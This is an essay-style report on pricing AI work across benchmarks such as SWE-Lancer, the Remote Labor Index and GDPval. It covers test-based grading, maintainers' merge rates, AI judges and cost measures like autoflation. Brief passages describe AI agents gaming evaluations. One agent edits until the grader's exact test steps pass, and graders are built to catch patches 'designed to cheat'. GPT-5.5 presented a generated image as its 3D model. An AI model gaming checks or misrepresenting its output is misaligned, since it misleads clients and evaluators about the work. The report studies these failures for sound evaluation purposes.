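More expensive work tends to take people longer. Mazeika and colleagues found a correlation of 0.785 between price and hours in the Remote Labor Index, after putting both on a logarithmic scale so that the largest projects did not dominate. Squaring 0.785 gives 0.62, so differences in hours account for about 62% of the variation in price on that scale.

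Brand and Burnham take the correlation as a sign that the reported hours are fairly realistic. The correlation is weaker support than it looks, because the same person supplied both the price and the hours, and a freelancer who remembers only the price may work out the hours from their usual rate. The correlation also has large exceptions. The most expensive of the ten public projects, a set of interior designs for an apartment, took 22 hours, while a cheaper one, a 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds, took 60.

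Time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Brand and Burnham suspect that the multimedia projects take so long because they involve many fiddly details. A project can take a person a week without including any step that most professionals would find hard.

The evidence on whether higher-priced tasks are harder for AI is mixed. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did best against the professionals on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse as tasks got longer. GDPval values a task at its hours times a wage, so within an occupation the longer tasks are also the more expensive ones, and dollar value does rise with difficulty. The Remote Labor Index offers little evidence either way. Its best early agent, Manus, completed about six projects worth $1,720 in total, an average of $287. That is less than half the average price of all projects but above the $200 median,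 and six successes are too few to show a pattern.

The security patches, by contrast, suggest that higher-priced tasks are not generally harder. Four of the eight agents that Zhang and colleagues tested earned less than $4,500 each, so they must have failed the patch with the $7,621 award. The other four earned more than $11,000 each and almost certainly completed it. Excluding this patch, the weaker agents, which fixed 35% to 50% of the flaws, earned $213 to $230 per successful patch, while the stronger agents, which fixed 60% to 90%, earned $159 to $194. If expensive patches were generally harder, the weaker agents should have completed mostly cheap ones and earned less per patch. Forty flaws make a small sample, but the result fits the way these awards are set, since the price of a fix depends on how dangerous the flaw is.

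### The case for using prices anyway

Someone actually paid many, if not all, of these sums. When Expensify offers $1,000 to fix an issue, it loses money if the price is too high and may not find a good developer if it is too low, whereas a person who rates a task's difficulty risks nothing by getting it wrong. The bounty is also set before anyone tests an AI on the task, so the makers of a benchmark can't adjust it to suit their results.

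A five-point difficulty scale also cannot record that one job is a hundred times the size of another, whereas a price or a count of hours can. In GDPval, experts rated the difficulty of tasks from 1 to 5, and at least half of the ratings fell between 3 and 4. The dollar values of the middle half of the tasks ran from $71 to $354, a fivefold range.

This defence is strongest for posted bounties, where anyone can open the issue and read the sum. It is weaker for the prices in the Remote Labor Index, which come from the sellers' own reports and include some estimates, and it doesn't apply to GDPval's values, which nobody paid. A paid bounty shows only that both sides accepted the sum. If Expensify offers $1,000 for an hour's work, a developer will gladly accept, and the record won't show that Expensify overpaid.

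Prices are most informative when one buyer set them all within a short period. If Expensify offers $250 for one repair and $1,000 for another, people who know the app probably expected the second to take more work or cared more about having it done. Prices can't be compared this way across benchmarks, because at the average rates above, $1,000 of credit represents about 19 hours of human work in GDPval and about 46 hours in the Remote Labor Index.

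## How a solution is judged good enough to be paid

Expensify pays for a fix once a reviewer has approved the code, the company has merged it and a week has passed without a regression. SWE-Lancer credits a model with the same amount if the fixed app passes a set of browser tests, so a patch can meet one standard and fail the other.

### From a patch to a pass

In the Inspect Evals version, according to its documentation, the agent changes the app's code inside a container, an isolated copy of a computer system. The grading program then rebuilds the source code into files a browser can run and starts the app on a local server. Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser automatically, opens the app and follows the engineers' test steps, clicking, typing and checking what appears on the screen. The model earns the task's full price if the tests pass and nothing if they fail, even if the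 repair was almost right.

These tests can be fairly elaborate. The Decoder reports that the test for a bug in users' profile pictures logs in, uploads pictures and checks how they behave between accounts. A fix that corrects the picture only on the uploader's screen would presumably fail.

The user tool lets the agent go through the same sequence of steps before it submits. This makes the test more realistic in one way, since freelancers also try out their repairs, but freelancers can't run the reviewer's own checks beforehand. An agent that keeps editing until those particular steps work may produce a repair that works for little else. Researchers can also switch the tool off, so anyone comparing two scores should check whether both agents had it.

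The agent is less well equipped to check that the rest of the app still works. Expensify's full automated test suite takes about nine minutes, but Inspect Evals by default stops any command from the agent after three, so the agent would have to run the suite in pieces or in the background. The final grading steps that Inspect Evals lists don't include the suite, whereas SWE-bench does check that older functions still work.

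Researchers can also run each task several times, in which case Inspect Evals counts the task as solved if any attempt passes. A model with a 20% chance of solving each task in one attempt would solve about 67% of them in five, and its earnings would more than triple. A client who received five patches would still have to find out which one worked. The default is a single attempt, which is closer to how a freelancer delivers work.

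### What a passing patch can still get wrong

A browser test can detect failures that a unit test would miss. For the vanishing expenses, a unit test might call the deletion code and check that it creates a record with the right merchant and amount. That test would pass even if the chat never displayed the record. A browser test deletes an expense as the employee and looks for the message in the chat, so every part between the button and the screen has to work.

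Browser tests also leave the programmer more freedom than unit tests do. A unit test has to call code by name, and some tests in SWE-bench Verified require a name that the issue never mentions. Valid repairs then fail, as OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains. A browser test doesn't depend on function names, although it can also reject a valid repair if it looks for a button with one exact label.

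However, a browser test follows only the paths its author thought of. A fix to expense reports could break the company cards page, and a test that never opens that page would still pass. SWE-Lancer has no equivalent of Expensify's seven-day wait for such regressions to appear.

Tests can miss security flaws for a similar reason. They usually simulate an honest user. If an agent fixes the missing message but also lets any employee delete a colleague's expenses, a test in which an employee deletes only their own expense would still pass.

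The test also doesn't examine how the code is written. An agent might copy 40 lines that already exist elsewhere in the app instead of reusing them. The app would behave correctly, but a programmer who later corrects one copy may not know about the other.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of poor code that behaves correctly. The task was to create one function for printing warnings and use it for every warning in a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. The project's maintainer had made this a reason to reject the patch.

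### Whether maintainers would merge the code

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how often code that passes tests would fail a review. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI models. The pull requests addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified and came from five models, the oldest a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers either accepted each pull request or requested changes, and gave a reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written the code.

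The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. On average, they judged the human repairs to be about 90% of the way to a mergeable state. METR therefore reports the AI results as a percentage of the human acceptance rate. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

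Some of the maintainers' objections were to style or to departures from the project's conventions. In other cases, they found that the patch broke other code or did not properly fix the issue. Better tests could have caught these functional failures.

The stricter standard also makes the tasks a model can do appear shorter. METR estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The individual estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, but METR considers the large difference between the two measures its most reliable finding on task length.

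Each model in METR's study had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after comments, so METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that agents' pull requests succeed when the agents respond to feedback and move towards what reviewers want. With a round or two of comments, the models in METR's study might have got many more patches accepted. SWE-Lancer does not give models review comments either, so METR's one-attempt results are a reasonable guide to what a test-based score contains.

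Other features of the study could have biased the result in either direction. The maintainers ignored missing tests, which helped the AI patches. They also worked without the automated checks that projects normally run, and some may have recognised the old human fixes. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed SWE-bench's tests, but when it checked 27 issues, it found one where they would have accepted such a patch.

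It is unclear how far the result applies to SWE-Lancer. Its browser tests should pass fewer patches that don't fix the problem, but reviewers would still object to code quality. If Expensify's reviewers also accepted about half of the passing patches without changes, regardless of task price, then about $50,000 of every $100,000 credited to a model for coding would be for patches they would accept.

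### Turning a maintainer's standards into a test

FrontierCode is an attempt by Cognition to automate the maintainer's decision. Cognition sells the coding agent Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the first set of tasks and decided which faults would make them refuse a patch. A patch with any of these faults scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted score for everything else, including style and readability.

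The grading includes ordinary tests and a limit on which files and how many lines the agent may change. An AI model reviews the parts that no fixed test can check. If the agent writes its own tests, the grader runs them on the original, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there would not have detected the bug.

This kind of grading is expensive. Lu and colleagues report that each task took its maintainer more than 40 hours. At that rate, the 198 public coding tasks in SWE-Lancer would need about 7,900 hours. Those tasks are priced at $189,300 in total, or about $24 per hour of grading work, so writing the grading checks could easily cost more than the repairs.

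The newest models still fall well short of these standards. On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), a harder version that puts more weight on thoroughness, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. For example, if an issue describes a bug that also exists in a neighbouring part of the code, the agent should find and fix it in both places.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) uses a similar method on 100 tasks written by practising engineers. Before using a grader, Pigott checks that it gives the reference solution full marks and the unchanged code zero. For nearly half the tasks, the grader must also correctly classify other patches, including lazy ones and ones designed to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 67.3%, but this includes partial credit, so it does not mean that a client would accept 67.3% of its work. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model got full marks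 in all five of its runs.

*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a LessWrong post, fits several curves to the merge rates of METR's five models. It finds that a flat line predicts them better than a rising one, and concludes that the models' programming had not improved for over a year. Five models are too few to support that conclusion, and the post reuses METR's reviews instead of collecting new ones. METR itself found only weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores. Newer models have since done much better on mergeability. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led the 100 hardest tasks of the original FrontierCode with 34.3%, and by October Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on a revised version, FrontierCode 1.1. The size of the increase is uncertain because the benchmark changed.

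A real merge doesn't prove that the work is good either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines AI patches meant to make programs faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower on its main workload. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the patch also passed on the unfixed code. FrontierCode's check on the agent's own tests would have caught such tests.

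Maintainers can overlook quality and security problems too. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), they merged 73.5% of the agents' pull requests for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors and poor style, though they often removed old ones. Maintainers also merged some changes that triggered warnings from the security scanner Bandit, with no visible discussion of the risk. Not every warning is a real fault, but a benchmark grader that matched maintainers' decisions perfectly would also reproduce their oversights. Cognition seems to have found the same problem, since its reference solution differs from the code that the project merged in 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0.

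### Choosing the manager's proposal

SWE-Lancer grades its choice tasks by comparing the model's choice with the manager's original pick, without running any code. This makes grading simple and consistent, but the score depends on how good the manager's decision was.

Several proposals may be good enough. Suppose two developers independently suggest the same repair in different words and the manager hires the one who posted first. A model that picks the other proposal earns nothing, even though it judged the code correctly. If a third of the tasks had two equally good proposals, even a perfect judge of code would match the manager only about 83% of the time. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human repairs that their projects had merged, so another Expensify manager might well have made some of these choices differently.

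Guessing pushes scores in the other direction. Early results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since replaced, show how much it can matter. According to Inspect Evals, GPT-4o originally solved 8.0% of the public coding tasks and 37.0% of the choice tasks. It seems to be more than four times as good at managing as at coding. But blind guessing alone would get up to 27% of the choices right. Suppose GPT-4o knew the answer to some share *k* of the tasks and guessed blindly on the rest:

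*k* + 0.27 × (1 − *k*) = 0.37

This gives *k* ≈ 0.14. On that assumption, GPT-4o answered about 14% of the choice tasks correctly without guessing, which is much closer to its 8.0% on coding.

The same correction removes the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the first results. It solved 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the choice tasks, but the corrected figure for the choice tasks is about 25%. The assumption is crude, because a model can often rule out one bad proposal and guess among the others. Still, most of the apparent skill at management could come from the format.

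The scaffold also affects scores. In a partial run of 100 choice tasks, Inspect Evals recorded 46% for GPT-4o, nine percentage points above the original result, though a sample of that size can be off by several points by chance.

Choosing the correct plan for a repair earns the repair's full price. If GPT-4o solved tasks in the current public set at its early rates, it would therefore earn about $15,000 from coding and $98,000 from choosing plans, at average prices.

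Expensify pays people for judgement, but the reviewer's $250 in the case of the vanishing expenses covered checking the finished code and writing steps to test it. A fairer price for a choice task would reflect only the time needed to compare the proposals. If that took half an hour of a ten-hour job, a $250 task would be worth $12.50. At the same ratio, all the public choice tasks together would be worth about $13,000 instead of $264,500.

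### Judging as a reasonable client

Most projects in the Remote Labor Index have no single correct answer that a program could check. Mazeika and colleagues therefore had people compare each AI deliverable with the one the professional had made. The judges read the brief, inspected both sets of files and gave a rating from 1 to 3, with a written reason:

1. The AI's work is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
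2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the professional's work.

A rating of 2 or 3 counts as a success. Three people judged each project independently, and the majority decided.

The researchers first tried detailed checklists for each project, but switched to an overall judgement because a design could satisfy the checklist and still look unprofessional. The judges also had to allow for flaws in the human work, so if the professional had left out something minor, the AI could too.

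Many failures were easy to spot. The judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One deliverable could have several of these faults. Some videos lasted 8 seconds when the brief asked for 8 minutes. A judge who found a fatal flaw could stop there, and the average judgement took 11.4 minutes.

The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy when almost everything fails. Two people who each passed a random 2.5% of the projects would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly all of them. The figure is therefore weak evidence of whether judges agree on work that is nearly good enough. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work improves, and suggest using more experienced judges and giving them more time.

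The researchers checked for wrongly accepted work more thoroughly than for wrongly rejected work. They re-examined every deliverable that the judges had passed, which was practical because there were so few. To look for wrongly rejected work, two of the researchers re-examined one AI deliverable from each of 50 random projects and found no mistakes. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level, or about 14 wrongly rejected deliverables across 240 projects. That is more than twice the number of successes by the best early agent. The most likely number is much lower, but the check can't rule out that the early scores were several percentage points too low.

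Brand and Burnham raise a more basic doubt. The researchers told the judges to think like a reasonable client, but it isn't clear what else led them to judge as someone spending money would, rather than by superficial features. The judges also saw the professional's finished work beside the AI's, whereas the original client had only the brief and may have been easier to please. But a client who uses the work for months can find faults that no one would notice in 11 minutes. With so little time, a judge probably tries out a web game or an interactive chart without studying the code, so untidy or duplicated code could pass here too.

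### An AI judge that passed too much

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with the company Scale AI, tried to automate it. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI agent that opens both deliverables in real applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the agent's passing threshold until its overall pass rate for four older models roughly matched the human judges'. They then used the agent to judge two newer models at the same threshold.

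| Models | Passed by human judges | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

On 240 projects, these percentages mean that the human judges accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's deliverables and the AI judge accepted 43. The AI judge therefore accepted at least 28 deliverables that the human judges had rejected. For Opus 4.8, the numbers are 20 and 45, so there were at least 25 such deliverables.

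The judge ranked the models much more accurately than it scored them. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order. A judge like this could help a developer find the best of several agents. But calculating a dollar total requires knowing which projects succeeded, because each has its own price, and more than half of the successes the judge reported for the newer models were false.

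The Center for AI Safety attributes the errors to the AI judge's difficulty using professional software, a weakness shared by the agents it assesses. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that supposedly showed its 3D model. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D file and examine the shapes. An AI judge that can't use the program reliably may look only at the picture.

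How the researchers set the threshold also explains part of the result. They set it by matching the total number of passes on models whose work was usually bad. A judge can get that total right while passing some of the wrong projects. Once newer models produce work that looks professional at first sight, many more deliverables have flaws that only a careful inspection would reveal, and these deliverables pass under the old threshold.

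The new models' scaffold may have made this worse. It included a second AI agent that criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found this improved the results. But this process can remove only the faults that an AI can find, which are the same faults for which an AI judge would have rejected the work.

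## From tasks solved to dollars earned and dollars saved

After tests or judges decide which of a model's solutions pass, researchers can add up the prices of those tasks to get the money earned. To work out what a client would save, they also have to subtract the cost of running the model, including on the tasks it fails, and of having someone check the results. These costs can wipe out the client's savings even if the model completes two thirds of the projects.

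### Earned share

The earned share is the summed prices of the solved tasks divided by the summed prices of all tasks:

earned share = Σ(price × solved) / Σ(price)

Here "solved" is 1 if the model completes the task and 0 otherwise. For SWE-Lancer, Inspect Evals reports the numerator of this fraction as "Money Total", next to the solve rate. If all tasks had the same price, the earned share would equal the solve rate. When prices differ, the earned share is lower than the solve rate if the model completes mostly cheap tasks and higher if it completes mostly expensive ones.

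The first agents tested on the Remote Labor Index, in autumn 2025, completed mostly cheap tasks. Mazeika and colleagues published each agent's automation rate (the index's solve rate) and its earnings out of a possible $143,991. The table's other columns are calculated from those figures.

| Agent | Projects completed | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Earned share | Average per completed project |
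|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% | $287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% | $256 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% | $172 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% | $295 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% | $105 |

Every agent's earned share is less than half its automation rate. Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 completed five projects each, but Sonnet earned about 50% more. GPT-5 completed one project fewer than Grok but earned $322 more. A single project worth a few hundred dollars could account for either gap, so neither is strong evidence of a difference between the models.

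Mazeika and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with a scaffold that operates a graphical desktop. GPT-5 completed two projects and earned $858, the same amount Grok earned from five. The match may be a coincidence, or someone may have copied a figure into the wrong row.

### How one expensive task can decide the result

Suppose a benchmark has 99 tasks at $250 each and one at $32,000, the top price in SWE-Lancer. The $32,000 task accounts for 56% of the $56,750 total, so a model that completes only the other 99 tasks earns 44% of the money.

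The effective number of tasks measures this concentration:

effective number = (Σ price)² / Σ(price²)

A benchmark's effective number of tasks is the number of equally priced tasks whose total would vary as much by chance as the benchmark's. It is 100 for a hundred tasks at the same price, and about 3.1 for the benchmark with the $32,000 task.

This number determines the error margin. Suppose a model has the same chance *q* of completing each task, and success on one task doesn't affect the others. The standard error, which is the typical distance between one run's result and the long-run average, is then

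√(*q*(1 − *q*) / *N*)

*N* is the actual number of tasks for the solve rate and the effective number for the earned share. When *q* is 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points for the solve rate and 28 for the earned share.

A single expensive task can also distort comparisons between models. If two equally good models each have a 50% chance of completing every task, then half the time exactly one of them completes the $32,000 task, and that model leads by an average of 56 percentage points in earned share. Their solve rates would rarely differ by more than about 14 points.

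Real benchmarks are less extreme, but their effective size is still much smaller than their task count. In the Remote Labor Index, one project costs $22,500. Even if all the other priced projects cost the same as each other, the effective size would be about 36. Their prices vary a lot, so the true figure is lower. The same calculation gives SWE-Lancer, which has 1,488 tasks, an effective size of at most about 600.

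If Manus had also completed the $22,500 project, its automation rate would have risen from 2.5% to 2.9% and its earnings from $1,720 to $24,220. The earnings of better models can also depend heavily on this project. In 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 38 projects (15.8%). At the average price, these would be worth about $24,000, so its total could nearly double depending on whether the $22,500 project is among them.

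Even the automation rates of the early agents are uncertain. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a public leaderboard, gives no confidence intervals for them, but the usual formula for a proportion gives a 95% interval of about 1.2% to 5.3% for Manus, which succeeded on six of 240 projects. That range includes the rates of Sonnet, Grok, GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent.

Researchers can estimate such margins by resampling. A program draws a new list of tasks of the same length at random from the original list, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It repeats this thousands of times, and researchers use the spread of the scores to estimate the margin. With the 100-task benchmark above, about 37% of the draws would leave out the $32,000 task and others would include it two or three times, so the earned share would vary noticeably between draws.

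*Robo-SWE* (2026) uses this method on 236 repair tasks from robot software. The researchers ran five combinations of model, scaffold and effort setting three times each, using current models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Every run solved the same 83 tasks, no run solved another 81, and results varied on the remaining 72. Only those 72 tasks can distinguish the agents, so if the tasks had prices, one expensive task among them could determine the ranking.

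### What repeated attempts do to the total

Allowing several attempts per task raises total earnings, and a single expensive task can raise them a lot. A model with a 10% chance of completing the $32,000 task on each attempt earns an average of $3,200 from it with one attempt and about $13,100 with five.

Extra attempts also cost money, and each new success costs more than the last. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) used four recorded runs of a GPT-5 agent on 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks to calculate what would happen if the agent stopped as soon as it succeeded. After each failure, the agent starts again from the original files with no information about what went wrong.

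| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed | Average spending per task | Cost of each added success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.42 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.61 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $0.77 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $0.93 | $10.14 |

The cost per success rises because the agent tends to solve the easy tasks first. In Huang's example, the agent has a 90% chance of solving each task in half the collection and a 10% chance on each of the rest. After one attempt, nine out of ten unsolved tasks are hard, so most second attempts fail. If the agent had a 50% chance on every task, second attempts would succeed as often as first attempts, and the cost per success would not change.

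Ten dollars for an added success is still cheap compared with a $250 bounty, but Huang's calculation assumes that something checks each attempt immediately and for free, as a benchmark's tests do. Without such tests, a client needs a person to check every attempt. The fourth attempt is made on the 31.5% of tasks that are still unsolved and completes another 1.5% of all tasks, so the client would have to check about 21 attempts to find one more success. At $30 per check, that success would cost about $640, including the original $10.

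### Autoflation

Mazeika and colleagues also wanted to measure how much cheaper AI makes a fixed set of projects. They compare this to a price index, which follows the cost of the same basket of goods over time. Their measure, autoflation, is the percentage fall in the cost of the set when each project is done by the cheapest successful method, human or AI:

autoflation = 1 − Σ(cost of the cheapest successful method) / Σ(human price)

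Suppose a client has three projects, and an AI agent tries all of them.

| Project | Human price | Cost of the AI attempt | Result | Cheapest successful method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 | $20 | Accepted | $20 |
| Second | $200 | $50 | Accepted | $50 |
| Third | $600 | $150 | Rejected | $600 |
| Total | $900 | $220 | | $670 |

The agent's solve rate is 67%. It earns $300 of the $900, an earned share of 33%. A client who uses the cheapest method for each project pays $670 instead of $900, so autoflation is 26%.

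Scale Labs defines a similar-sounding measure, "cost savings", that can differ greatly from autoflation. It averages the percentage saved on each project. The client saves 80% on the first project, 75% on the second and nothing on the third, for an average of 52%. This is twice the autoflation figure, because the $100 project counts as much as the $600 one. A client who wants to know how far the total bill will fall needs autoflation.

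Autoflation also pools the agents by taking the cheapest success on each project from any agent tested. Adding another agent can therefore raise the figure but never lower it, even if the new agent is worse than the old ones. A client could match the result only by knowing which agent to pick for each project. Pooling made little difference for the first agents on the Remote Labor Index. Their earnings, including those from GPT-5's second scaffold, add up to $6,626, so autoflation could not have exceeded 4.6%, even if no two agents had completed the same project and all their work had been free.

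### Paying for failures and checks

The autoflation figure leaves out the $150 that the client spent on the failed third project. Mazeika and colleagues treat the cost of a failed attempt as infinite, so the formula uses only the human price of $600 for that project. But the client pays both amounts, which raises the total bill to $820 and reduces the saving from 26% to 9%.

Someone also has to check the AI's work. Clients check human work too, so only the extra checking time counts. If that extra checking costs $30 per project, including the failed one, the bill rises by $90 to $910. The client now pays 1% more than if people had done everything.

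A client who knew in advance that the agent would fail the third project could give it straight to a person. That client would pay $730, including the extra checks on the first two projects, and save 19%. Autoflation assumes that every client can predict such failures perfectly. Real clients can probably predict some of them, since someone who has seen an agent fail at several animations may stop giving it animations.

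Failed runs can cost more than successful ones. AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens and the median successful one used 81,510. The comparison covers many combinations of model and scaffold but only one software task, so the ratio may differ on other tasks. The pattern is plausible, though, because an agent that is stuck will often keep trying.

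For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues include both kinds of cost in a formula they call "try once, then fix":

expected cost = model cost + review cost + (1 − win rate) × human cost

They calculate time in the same way. OpenAI announced that models could do GDPval's tasks roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, but that comparison leaves out review and repair. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that GPT-5 makes the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster when both are included. Lijo also calculates that review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times, even if GPT-5 never failed.

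Using overall averages in this formula can hide a loss. In the three-project example, the average human price is $300, the average AI attempt costs about $73, a check costs $30, and one attempt in three fails. The formula gives an expected cost of $203 per project, a saving of 32%, but the client actually loses 1% because the failed project was the most expensive one.

Skipping the checks would save $30 per project but let faulty work through. Lijo suggests calculating how large the loss from a fault must be before the AI stops being worthwhile. If the AI saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra faults per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each extra fault takes less than 600 minutes to deal with on average. That is likely for a misplaced button but may not be for a fault that deletes customers' expenses.

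AI can also check the work at very low prices. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), 270 reviews of code patches by a Claude Opus model cost $23.30, or about 9 cents each, while Expensify paid $250 to the human who reviewed the vanishing expenses fix. AI review saves money only if it catches the faults that the human would have caught, but AI can miss faults. The AI judge of the Remote Labor Index wrongly accepted at least 25 of Opus 4.8's 240 deliverables.

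### GitTaskBench's alpha

*GitTaskBench* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the agent's costs directly. It has 54 everyday jobs, such as colouring an old photo or removing noise from a recording. For each one, the agent is given an open-source project and must install the software and work out how to use it to do the job. People needed an average of 1.34 hours per job.

The alpha score is the average net benefit per task:

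α = (1/*n*) × Σ[(*T* × *MV* × *Q*) − *C*]

- *n* is the number of tasks.
- *T* is 1 if the agent runs the project's code and produces a usable file, and 0 otherwise.
- *MV* is the market value, which Ni and colleagues take from fees that freelancers advertise for similar work. Restoring a photo is worth about $10.
- *Q* is quality, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Five people compare the agent's output with the best human result, and the most common rating counts.
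- *C* is what the agent's use of the model costs.

Unlike autoflation, alpha counts failures against the agent. If the two accepted projects in the earlier example get full marks for quality and the third produces nothing usable, the agent earns $300 and spends $220. The $80 difference equals the client's total saving before the extra checks. Dividing it by three projects gives an alpha of about $27 per project.

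With partial credit, alpha can overstate what the client saves. Suppose the agent's third deliverable is a usable file, but the raters see a large gap between it and the human version and give it a quality of 0.25. The formula counts it as a quarter of $600, and alpha rises to about $77. The client still can't use the work and has to pay a person $600. Alpha also leaves out the cost of checking the agent's work.

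Ni and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. The table below shows how four of them performed with the OpenHands scaffold. The last column is the cost per task divided by the share of tasks that met the benchmark's quality thresholds.

| Model | Usable output | Met the thresholds | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 72.2% | 48.2% | $29.80 | $62 |
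| GPT-4.1 | 55.6% | 42.6% | $0.94 | $2.21 |
| Claude 3.5 | 53.7% | 40.7% | $8.95 | $22 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 45.4% | 26.9% | $1.31 | $4.88 |

Claude 3.7 solved the most tasks but cost about 30 times as much as GPT-4.1. At $29.80 per attempt, it would lose money on every $10 photo task, however good the result. Ni and colleagues calculated alpha for the other three models and found that image tasks worth $5 to $10 often lost money once the average attempt cost more than $1 or $2. The largest gains came from tasks with high market value, such as analysing movement in a video.

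DeepSeek V3 had the highest total alpha, although it solved fewer tasks than GPT-4.1 and cost more to run. It must have solved higher-priced tasks, or the raters must have given its work better marks. With only 54 tasks, a few expensive ones could easily have put it first. GPT-4.1 had fewer large losses, so a client with many small jobs might still prefer it.

*Joules-to-GDP* makes a similar subtraction for GDPval's public tasks but gives no partial credit. The open model GLM 5.2 produced work worth an average of $74.19 per task and cost less than $2 per task to run, for a net value of $72.27. These values are rough, because a small AI model judged the work and agreed with human experts in only 23 of 32 comparisons.

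The amount saved depends on the human alternative. In the same study, GLM 5.2's net value fell by 70% when the researchers compared it with experts who used AI themselves. Those experts needed about 23% less time, and their work was harder to match. Savings estimates based on old freelance prices will therefore be too high if freelancers now use AI and charge less.

### Cost per successful task

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, proposed a simple way to include failures:

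cost per success = cost per attempt / chance of success

An agent that costs $5 per attempt and succeeds one time in five costs an average of $25 per success. Erol and colleagues compare this cost with the price of a human expert and take the lower figure. In the example with three projects, suppose each attempt at the third project costs $150 and has a 10% chance of success. A success would cost an average of $1,500, so hiring a person for $600 would be cheaper. With a 50% chance, a success would cost an average of $300, so the agent would be the better choice. The method assumes that the client can keep trying and recognise a success.

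Several studies from 2026 report success rates and costs for coding agents. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) compares four agent set-ups on 300 tasks. The most accurate solved 76.7% at $0.68 per success, and the cheapest solved 65.7% at $0.16. *SWE Atlas* (2026) has agents answer questions about code and write tests. GPT-5.4 solved about 40% of the tasks at $1.90 per attempt, which works out to roughly $4.75 per success. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 15% at $0.35 per attempt, or roughly $2.30 per success.

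Larger jobs cost more. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), agents had to clarify a client's incomplete requirements and then build the software. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $5.39 per task and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $11.03, and Astra's finished software also scored higher.

An agent with a low cost per success can still be more expensive overall, because someone has to do the tasks it fails. Suppose a company pays a person $250 for each failure in the set of 300 tasks. The cheapest agent costs about $31 to run but fails 103 tasks, for a total of about $25,800. The most accurate agent costs $156 and fails 70 tasks, for a total of about $17,700. The company saves roughly $8,100 by using the most accurate agent, even though each success costs four times as much.

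### Spending on the Remote Labor Index

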